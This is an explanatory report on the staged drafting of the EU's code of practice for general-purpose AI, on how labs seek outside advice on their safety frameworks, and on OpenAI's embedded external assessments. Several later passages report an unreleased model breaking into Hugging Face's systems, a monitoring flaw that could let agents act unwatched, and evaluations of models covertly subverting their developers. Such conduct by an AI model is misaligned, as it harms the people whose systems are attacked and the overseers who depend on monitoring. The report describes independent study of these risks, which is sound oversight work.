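Staged drafting means publishing several drafts and revising each one after a round of feedback. The EU used this method from July 2024 to July 2025 to write its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Because the drafts are public, anyone can compare them to see when a provision changed, though the drafters didn't always say who had asked for the change.

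### From the first call to the final text

The AI Office initially leaned towards a closed drafting process. It chose a more open one after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 30 July 2024 the Office invited organisations and experts to sign up by 25 August to take part in the drafting. It also asked for written views on what the code should contain, and had received 427 submissions when that consultation closed in September.

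The AI Office then appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; Rishi Bommasani, who helped write California's 2025 report; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office looked for expertise, independence (including having no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries. The experts wrote the code, with legal advice and organisational help from the AI Office.

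Nearly 1,000 people attended the online plenary that opened the process on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). CSIS reports that academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds of the participants, industry 21% and model providers 4%. If those categories don't overlap, fewer than one in ten participants came from all other groups, including campaign groups and rightsholders.

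Participants joined one or more of four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern nearly all providers of general-purpose models. The other three dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance, but only for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act uses this term for dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could have large effects across the EU. It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

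| Stage | Published or opened | Feedback closed | Time to respond | Written responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 days | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days | Unclear |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None | None |

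The AI Office's reported totals leave the number of responses to the third draft unclear. CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the AI Office's closing message to participants, which lists more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and more than 1,600 responses "across three drafting iterations". The first two drafts drew 690 responses. Taken literally, the message means the third drew more than 900. If the AI Office also counted responses to the initial consultation, the third draft drew about 480, which is closer to the totals for the earlier rounds.

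The chairs had three weeks to write a second draft based on the 354 responses to the first. They explained in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) that they had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding detail. They warned participants that they might still remove suggestions they had accepted, and that they might not yet have dealt with passages left unchanged. Participants whose advice was missing from the second draft therefore couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it or run out of time.

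### What participants and providers could do

Members of a working group had four ways to respond to a draft, according to the law journal MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*:

- answer polls during an online meeting
- ask to speak at a meeting, where the organisers selected ten speakers in advance
- send written questions through an online form
- fill in a questionnaire about the draft.

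Each group had about 300 members. If a group met once for each draft and nobody spoke twice, about 30 members, or one in ten, could address the chairs over the whole process. Polls reached everyone at a meeting, but the chairs chose the questions, and the results did not show why people voted as they did.

The questionnaire let participants go into the most detail. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), they indicated which working groups they belonged to and which sections they wanted to discuss, so the chairs could sort the comments by subject. The chairs had also placed open questions throughout Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), such as how the code should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These questions showed participants which points were still undecided, and someone with little time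 could answer just one.

Providers could use the same channels and also attend separate workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Commission invited them because they were the "main addressees" of the code. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The chairs listed it among that draft's sources but listed no equivalent meeting with campaign groups or academics.

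Officials took minutes at the workshops and promised to share them with everyone in the plenary, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Other participants could find out afterwards what providers had argued, but they couldn't challenge a claim during the discussion, when a chair might have asked the company for evidence.

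In late November and December 2024, the chairs also presented their work to representatives of the member states and to a working group of the European Parliament.

### Outside assessment of models

In the first draft, the chairs asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. This testing was meant to make risk assessments more accurate and give outsiders some assurance. The chairs hadn't settled who would qualify as a tester or when outside testing would be unnecessary, and they asked participants about both.

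The second draft contains boxes in which the chairs explain their changes, and the one on outside assessment describes conflicting responses. Some respondents wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that the field had too few established assessors and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and they feared it would become a form of prior approval. Other stakeholders, whom the chairs did not identify, insisted on mandatory testing. Everyone wanted to know what would make an assessor adequate.

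The chairs' compromise required outside assessors when a provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or when the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess a particular risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could do the assessment internally and explain why. A provider could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The chairs' criteria for adequacy were knowledge of the risk, technical skill, information security and independence from the provider.

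Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to obtain an independent assessment before release unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". This made outside assessment the default, which was probably a smaller change in practice than it sounds. The second draft already required outside assessment whenever a provider could not show that its model was no riskier than existing ones.

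Industry continued to object. One submission on the third draft recommended that the code encourage outside assessment but not require it. It argued that a recital in the AI Act's preamble allows for internal or external testing, and that few specialists could do the work.

The final text kept the requirement, but with exemptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply, or if it cannot appoint anyone suitably qualified. The final text also narrows the outsiders' task to evaluating the model. The third draft had them assess the model's systemic risks, with model evaluations as one part of that work.

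Providers therefore obtained exemptions but not the voluntary clause some of them wanted. The exemption for similar models has a sensible purpose, because repeating a costly test on a nearly identical model may reveal little. But it also gives companies a reason to describe a new model as similar to an old one, and the code relies on the AI Office to notice when that description is wrong.

Testing after release caused less disagreement at first. Few respondents objected to it in the first draft, so the chairs added detail. They proposed a "safe harbour", which protects outside researchers from legal action or loss of access if they follow agreed rules, and suggested giving them access within 30 days of a request. The extra detail drew new objections. An industry submission on the second draft complained that giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, along with time, engineering support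 and computing power, went far beyond existing practice.

### The list of systemic risks

The code lists dangers that every signatory must assess if its model falls into the systemic-risk category. A danger not on the list may receive little attention, because a provider has to study it only if the provider itself decides the danger is serious enough.

| Danger | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
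|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Large-scale manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control over a model | Named | Named, as loss of human oversight | Named | Named |
| AI that automates AI research | Named | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry |
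| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Named | Named | Optional | No separate entry |

Successive drafts of the code gave discrimination less weight. In the second draft, the chairs kept it on the main list of risks but narrowed the entry to exclude intentional misuse of a model and the lawful exercise of free expression. They put privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent on a second list, which signatories committed to considering. With this second list, the chairs answered a question they had asked about such images in the first draft.

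The chairs explained these changes without mentioning anyone who had asked for them. They referred to new criteria for choosing risks, including whether a provider can assess a risk by studying its own model. This criterion favours risks that show up in laboratory tests. A model's knowledge of pathogens can be tested before release, but discrimination may appear only when an employer uses the model to sort job applications.

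In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs moved discrimination to the second list and made it optional to consider that list. Later that month, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology. They objected that a code of practice was narrowing a law legislators had already agreed. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in response to the draft that the code had to reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them.

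The Act's wording partly supported the MEPs' position, because its definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. But the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can also discriminate against job applicants, so one could argue that this risk belongs under the Act's rules on high-risk uses. The counterargument is that an advanced model can carry the same bias into thousands of products at once, and that the companies using it may be unable to detect or correct it.

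As a compromise, the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires all signatories to assess four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify any other systemic risks from their model.

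Considering fundamental rights became a required step again, but discrimination did not return to the list of named dangers. Under the code, a provider that concludes its model poses no systemic risk to privacy or equality does not have to analyse those subjects further. The timing suggests that the objections to the third draft had some effect, but it doesn't show whether the MEPs, campaign groups or someone in the Commission persuaded the chairs.

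### What companies have to publish

The first draft required signatories to publish their safety framework and a report on each model's risks, which outside researchers would need to check the companies' safety claims. Signatories could remove passages if publishing them would substantially increase the danger, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The chairs asked participants how burdensome this would be.

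Providers answered that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. Their legal argument was reasonable. The Act requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders, but the article containing those duties does not mention publishing the results.

The second draft eased the rule by letting a company publish a "similar" document instead, such as the model card or system card that developers commonly release with a new model. The chairs wrote that they had eased it by letting companies remove sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost the same words. They also made the rule stricter by suggesting publication deadlines, including five days after release for the report on a model.

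The commitment became much weaker in the third draft. Signatories had to publish information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks only where this was necessary to assess and reduce those risks effectively, and the commitment no longer named the framework or the model report. In the final text, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies publish high-level summaries of both documents when this is needed to reduce risks. Models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt.

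Within eight months, a duty to publish full documents with some passages removed became a conditional duty to publish summaries. The AI Office still receives the reports, so a regulator can examine them, but independent researchers and journalists may see only a summary or nothing. Of the three provisions, this one offers the best evidence that providers influenced the text, because the chairs cited the providers' complaint as the reason for the first revision.

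### The dispute over providers' access

Campaigners and legal scholars criticised the separate workshops. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that the workshops had given large AI companies privileged access to the drafters. MediaLaws made a similar complaint and said the arrangement risked giving the impression that the code reflected the interests of the most powerful participants. It also pointed out that short deadlines favour organisations with staff to spare. The 66-page second draft came out six days before Christmas, so unpaid volunteers would have had to read it over the holidays.

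Some of the criticism in MediaLaws goes too far. The piece presents "involvement of all interested parties" as a requirement of Article 56, which only requires "due account" of their needs and interests. It also claims that the organisers never invited other stakeholders to a dedicated workshop, but in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs announced plans for extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. The announcement doesn't prove that these workshops took place. If they did, they came more than four months after the first workshop for providers, when most of the code's structure was in place.

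Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, by contrast, argued in an article for the IAPP (2024) that providers had too small a role. They read Article 56 as giving providers a larger part in the drafting than other groups, yet providers made up only 4% of the participants and had a single group in which to meet the chairs. They also thought the chairs had too little practical experience because so many were academics, and warned that providers might ignore a code they found unworkable.

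The number of participants does not settle which side was right, because an academic in a meeting of 300 people had less opportunity to influence the code than a company that spoke to the chairs in a small workshop. CSIS predicted in 2024 that the most relevant exchanges would probably take place in those workshops, because providers would have to carry out whatever the chairs wrote.

The explanation boxes in the second draft give partial evidence of whose concerns the chairs addressed. In four of the ten boxes in the chapter on companies' internal governance, the chairs name providers as the source of a concern. None of the ten names campaign groups or academics, although several mention "stakeholders" or "respondents" in general. One of the four boxes covers the report on a model's risks, which signatories originally had to send to the AI Office before release. Providers worried that this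 implied they needed approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release.

These boxes show that a small group of participants had a clear effect on the text, but the workshops may not have been the cause, since providers also sent written comments and spoke in the working groups. The drafters may also have accepted a company's technical objection because it was correct. To separate the effect of access from that of the argument's quality, one would need to compare the workshop minutes with the written comments to find changes that providers requested only in the workshops.

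The Commission's main defence was that providers needed separate meetings because the code was addressed to them. That is a good reason to meet with providers, whose engineers can explain which tests are feasible, but a weaker reason to exclude critics from those meetings. A campaign group could have brought an independent engineer to question a claim that a test was impossible, and companies could still have discussed trade secrets in private.

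The Commission published its assessment of the finished code on 1 August 2025. According to MediaLaws, the Commission found that the code took due account of the needs of affected parties, because documentation duties varied with a provider's size and role, and the copyright rules accounted for both providers and rightsholders. These reasons concern the code's content and do not address the complaint that some participants had more opportunity than others to influence it.

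### The dispute over scope and burden

Companies also complained that the code was too demanding. Padova and Thess objected that the AI Office's first questionnaire covered subjects beyond the core of the code, such as third-party audits and customer identity checks. They also worried that outside consultants might screen the comments and draw conclusions from them before the responsible officials read them.

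Some people outside the companies disagreed that the burden was excessive. Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought large companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, though he saw problems with the text. Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, found the second draft significantly better than the first, but criticised its ambiguous language and the procedural obstacles that kept a wider range of people from contributing.

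The chairs responded by simplifying the code, which went from 22 main headings in the first draft to 21 in the second, 18 in the third and 12 in the final text. This count overstates how much they cut, because merging two commitments shortens the list without removing a duty. They made a more substantial change to performance indicators, the measurable signs that a company is keeping a commitment. They introduced preliminary examples in the second draft, dropped them from the third and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

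The Commission accepted the lack of indicators in the code because it was new and its signatories differed in capacity, but it encouraged participants to develop some later. Without indicators, outsiders will find it harder to compare signatories. However, indicators can be a poor measure of safety if companies learn to meet them without reducing the danger.

### What the stages achieved and what they cost

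Drafting in stages let outsiders argue over a specific text and gave the chairs time to learn from the arguments. This process improved the provision on outside assessment, which began as a general wish for independent testing. After one round, it had conditions, exceptions and a description of a qualified assessor. A single call for comments on a finished draft would probably have revealed the same disagreement, but participants could not have examined the compromise.

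The chairs also told participants more about what had happened to their advice than officials did in most of the national consultations that Aaronson and Moreno studied. Their explanations were most useful in the second draft, where readers can often connect a change to a complaint. The third draft's list of commitments has no explanatory boxes, although by then the chairs were making some of their most contested choices.

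Nobody outside the process could comment on the last set of changes before they became final. The chairs finished the text 102 days after feedback on the third draft closed. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused during this period because of the criticism, and that providers were consulted. The exemptions for "similarly safe" models and the new treatment of fundamental rights reached their final form in those months. A two-week comment period, as long as the one for the first draft, would have fitted into that time, but it would also have given every side another chance to reopen points that the chairs considered settled.

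The process took just over 11 months. The AI Act had required a finished code by 2 May 2025, so the final text was almost ten weeks late. MediaLaws describes a three-month delay, which is closer to the delay measured from the AI Office's original plan to finish in April. The late publication left companies 23 days to read the final text and change their procedures before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. The Commission published its assessment only one day before that date.

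Eleven months is still fast for technical rules on this scale. CSIS notes that the usual European route, in which standards bodies write detailed technical requirements, takes much longer. NIST needed about 18 months for its AI Risk Management Framework. The staged process was slow mainly relative to the legislators' deadline. Most of the delay came after the third draft, when the hardest disagreements remained.

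### The later code on AI-generated content

The Commission used the same basic procedure for its next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, but with two working groups instead of four. One covered the duty of companies that build generative AI systems to mark the systems' output. The other covered the duty of organisations that use such systems to label deepfakes and certain published texts.

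The Commission planned two drafts before the final version, compared with three for the earlier code. Participants had 37 days to comment on the first draft, from 17 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. This was more than twice the time allowed for the earlier code's first draft, although it again included the Christmas holidays.

The longer period made it easier for small organisations to contribute, but participants still commented on a text that other people wrote and controlled. One part of the earlier dispute changed because the labelling duties also fall on broadcasters, publishers and other organisations that use AI. The Commission could no longer treat a few developers as the only businesses whose practical objections mattered.

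## How developers take outside advice on their own safety frameworks

A company writing its own safety framework decides whether to seek outside advice and from whom. It can show a draft to a few specialists in confidence, without publishing the draft or explaining how their advice changed it. Readers usually see only the finished text and whatever the company chooses to disclose about its advisers, whereas readers of the EU's code could compare successive drafts.

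### What companies promised in Seoul, and what state law adds

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it.

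A company can ask outsiders to assess risks, criticise its safety framework or check its compliance, and it may do one without the others. A biologist who tests whether a model can help grow a pathogen is assessing a risk. Someone who argues that the company's threshold for biological danger is too high is criticising the framework, and an auditor who looks for proof that the promised tests took place is checking compliance. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and credited "external collaborations" among other things, a phrase that could cover all three. Because the commitment includes the words "if at all", a signatory can also meet it by admitting that it consulted no one.

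State laws regulate the publication of safety frameworks more strictly than outside advice on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them, but the company doesn't have to show anyone a draft. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian model. Critics in both states will be able to respond to the published framework, but only after the company has adopted it.

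To meet its new legal duties, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code. It kept the older *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the gravest risks. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power.

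Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that certain executives, such as the heads of safety systems, information security and legal affairs, can propose changes to OpenAI's newer framework. Outside specialists test safeguards and advise internal safety groups, but an outsider who wanted different wording would probably have to persuade one of those executives to propose it.

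### Who advised on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a "beta" in December 2023 and invited feedback. It published the second version 16 months later. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) thanks "external researchers and industry peers" but names none of them. The company does not appear to have published the comments on the beta or a reply to them.

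In one footnote to its framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's framework. In another, it says Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what existing tools allow, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

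OpenAI used these criteria to reorganise its list. It made AI self-improvement a separate category, moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research, and removed persuasion. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gave its own reasons for each change and credited no outside adviser, so its explanation doesn't show whether a specialist in propaganda saw the draft or supported removing persuasion.

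The most easily traced outside influence thus came from competitors' published documents. This is a good argument for publishing frameworks, since a company can borrow a better rule without formal consultation. It is also a reason to be careful when several frameworks agree, because rival developers have similar commercial interests, and a criterion that suits them all may leave out a danger that matters to everyone else.

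OpenAI gives outsiders more defined roles once its framework is in use. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, can call on them at several points.

| Question | What outsiders can contribute | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| How could a severe harm come about? | Information for the company's description of the threat | None stated |
| Has a model crossed a threshold? | Independent tests of the model | OpenAI judges that deeper testing is warranted, and outside testing is available and feasible |
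| Do the safeguards work? | Attempts to break them | OpenAI judges that this is warranted, and high-quality testers are available |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | An expert opinion on the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group chooses to ask for one |

Most of this work concerns a particular model rather than the wording of the framework. The "methodology reviews" that OpenAI lists among its forms of external testing may be an exception, because in them outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. A reviewer who finds that a test measures the wrong skill gives the company a reason to rewrite the threshold that depends on that test.

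### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Time magazine reported that Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, had reviewed an early draft with Anthropic's permission. This does not show which passages Painter wanted changed or whether Anthropic changed them. OpenAI did not identify any outside readers of the 2025 revision of its own framework.

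When Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it described working with experts in industry, academia and government on the risks, tests and safeguards. It did not name the experts, so readers have little way to check whether the company took their advice.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of several developers. The shared elements include internal and external oversight, which METR describes as a way to encourage companies to carry out their policies, and periodic updates with a set procedure. Treating these as separate elements is useful because a company can invite outsiders to check whether it follows its commitments while leaving decisions about future commitments to its own executives.

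### Criticism after publication

Once a framework is public, anyone can review it, and a company that plans to revise it can treat the reviews as comments on the next version. OpenAI encourages this by calling its framework a "living document". These reviewers choose their own questions and sign no confidentiality agreement. But the framework is already in force while they review it, and the company has no duty to reply.

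The 2025 version drew several such reviews. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that dropping persuasion was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes. Sam Coggins and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that the framework did not guarantee any particular safeguard, partly because the chief executive could overrule the advice.

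OpenAI's text partly supports Adler and Coggins. It mentions fine-tuning a model during tests if OpenAI will release the model's weights, though it also says that letting customers fine-tune a model can require a new assessment. A model with "High" capabilities must have sufficient safeguards before release, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the people who benefit from a release decide what is sufficient.

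Another clause in OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If OpenAI had published a draft, commenters could have asked for an outside check before the clause took effect.

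OpenAI still relied on the 2025 text in September 2026, so the passage on fine-tuning and the leadership's power to overrule advice had not changed. However, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers "harmful manipulation", which comes close to persuasion, the category that OpenAI had removed a year earlier.

Etzioni and others may have helped persuade OpenAI to examine harmful manipulation again, but the EU's code is a simpler explanation. Its signatories must assess this risk, and OpenAI wrote the new document partly to explain how it follows the code. People who wanted the company to examine manipulation therefore seem to have achieved more through a public drafting process in Brussels than by criticising the company's own text. But the Preparedness Framework still has no threshold for persuasion at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

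### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. As background, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that another forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites both developments as signs of growing risk.

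The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside organisations would take part in the revision. It does not name them or explain their role, which could mean seeing a full draft, answering particular questions or only commenting on the result.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also committed to halting further development of any model that reached that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and described the safeguards it required, but the post still linked to the April 2025 framework.

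An expectation is less binding than a promise, and OpenAI had paused some work on Astra while it strengthened its controls. Even so, the safeguards for a Critical model were the largest gap in the 2025 text, so outside advice could have helped most there. OpenAI filled that gap for its first Critical model within weeks, without publishing a draft.

As of the end of November, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework or asked for public comment on one. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes how the company currently contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects them against misuse after release. Readers would need a revised framework to know what OpenAI commits to doing with the next model.

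It is also unclear who at OpenAI would receive outside advice. According to The Next Web's article on the rewrite, OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, attributes that claim to the Financial Times and adds that OpenAI disputes it and says the team still exists. The dispute matters because outside experts can do little if nobody at the company has the time and authority to write their comments into the framework.

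### OpenAI's embedded assessors

While the framework remained under revision, OpenAI gave outsiders more access to its models and systems. It began with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, which CNA describes in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

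The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the two organisations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything OpenAI redacted.

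In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, after Anthropic had promised to do so. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September.

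The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for each organisation.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
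| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo will test four specific claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. An outsider with training records and flagged incidents can find evidence against any of these claims, but none of them concerns whether OpenAI has set its thresholds in the right place.

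Apollo's conversations with employees are more restricted than its access to data. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If another employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

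The publication rules are better than the summer pilot's, at least for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the findings.

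The last rule helps prevent office gossip from being repeated as fact. It also gives OpenAI some control over the most sensitive evidence, since a worried employee's warning may be impossible to prove from documents. If readers learn that the company refused to confirm something, they know there is a gap but not how serious it is.

Several of the objections came from people who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, and was later one of three safety employees OpenAI fired. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, described outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised far more. The three are well informed but in dispute with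 their former employer. However, the evidence for the restrictions on staff contact and Slack does not rely on their accounts.

thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. OpenAI's protocols do provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. He also observed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A follow-up with Transluce, which both sides intend to hold in early 2027, would come closer, because OpenAI plans to share information on how test results affect its release decisions.

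OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Short pilots are a reasonable way to start a new kind of access, but Altman had used the words "employee-like access" before anyone had agreed on standards, and the company could have announced a narrower programme from the start.

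The assessors may still influence the next framework indirectly. If Apollo shows that OpenAI's monitors miss a kind of deception, the company will find it hard to keep a rule that relies on those monitors. OpenAI still decides whether to change the rule, and the published terms do not provide for the assessors to comment on a draft.

### Whether drafts need to be private

Companies have cited security and trade secrets as reasons to limit outsiders' access to their models or to redact reports. The same reasons, along with the need for speed, could justify showing a draft framework only to chosen advisers. But security and trade secrets are weaker reasons to restrict a draft framework, because the company intends to publish the framework.

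Security is the most convincing reason to keep outside advice private in a few subjects. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it plans to consult parts of the US government about that danger. A biologist explaining why a threshold is too high might have to describe a dangerous technique. A company can hear such advice in private and still publish the proposed threshold for others to discuss. It can also disclose that it consulted a specialist on the subject without repeating the advice.

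Trade secrets are a bigger concern with assessors than with advisers. CNA reports that AI companies worry an evaluator working in their offices could take proprietary information to a rival. In the summer pilot, researchers found real flaws while supervised and using company devices, which suggests that these precautions can reduce the risk without making the work useless. An adviser commenting on the wording of a draft doesn't need source code. The draft may reveal which products a company plans, but the company can remove those passages, as OpenAI already does when it redacts its published safety results.

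In an emergency, a developer can reasonably act before consulting the public. When OpenAI learned in August that Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems, it could not have waited for public comments before strengthening the model's controls. OpenAI revises the framework itself more slowly. The second version took 16 months, and more than three months after announcing the next rewrite, OpenAI had apparently still not published it. Participants in the EU's code had 14 days to comment on its first draft, and either interval was long enough for several comment periods of that length. A company in a hurry could also apply new rules immediately on an interim basis and invite objections while they are in force.

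## How states negotiate when companies hold the technical knowledge

OpenAI can adopt a new safety framework even if every outside expert objects, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a government whose participation matters to the others can hold out for different wording. Companies have no such veto, but they often know things that diplomats don't, such as whether an inspector could detect a violation or what an inspection would reveal to a competitor.

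### The stages of a treaty negotiation

Governments first agree on a mandate, which sets out what the talks may cover. Each delegation also gets instructions from its own capital.

| Stage | What happens | Where companies and campaign groups can speak |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments decide whether they want a treaty and on what subject | Preparatory studies and public consultations |
| Working text | A chair or secretariat writes a first draft | Written comments, and meetings open to observers |
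| Bracketed passages | Delegations put disputed wording in square brackets and bargain over it | Open sessions, or through a sympathetic government |
| Adoption | Governments approve the final wording | Very little, because the bargaining is over |
| Signature | A government signals that it intends to join | Campaigns and lobbying at home |
| Ratification | The state formally accepts the treaty's duties | Parliamentary hearings and debates |

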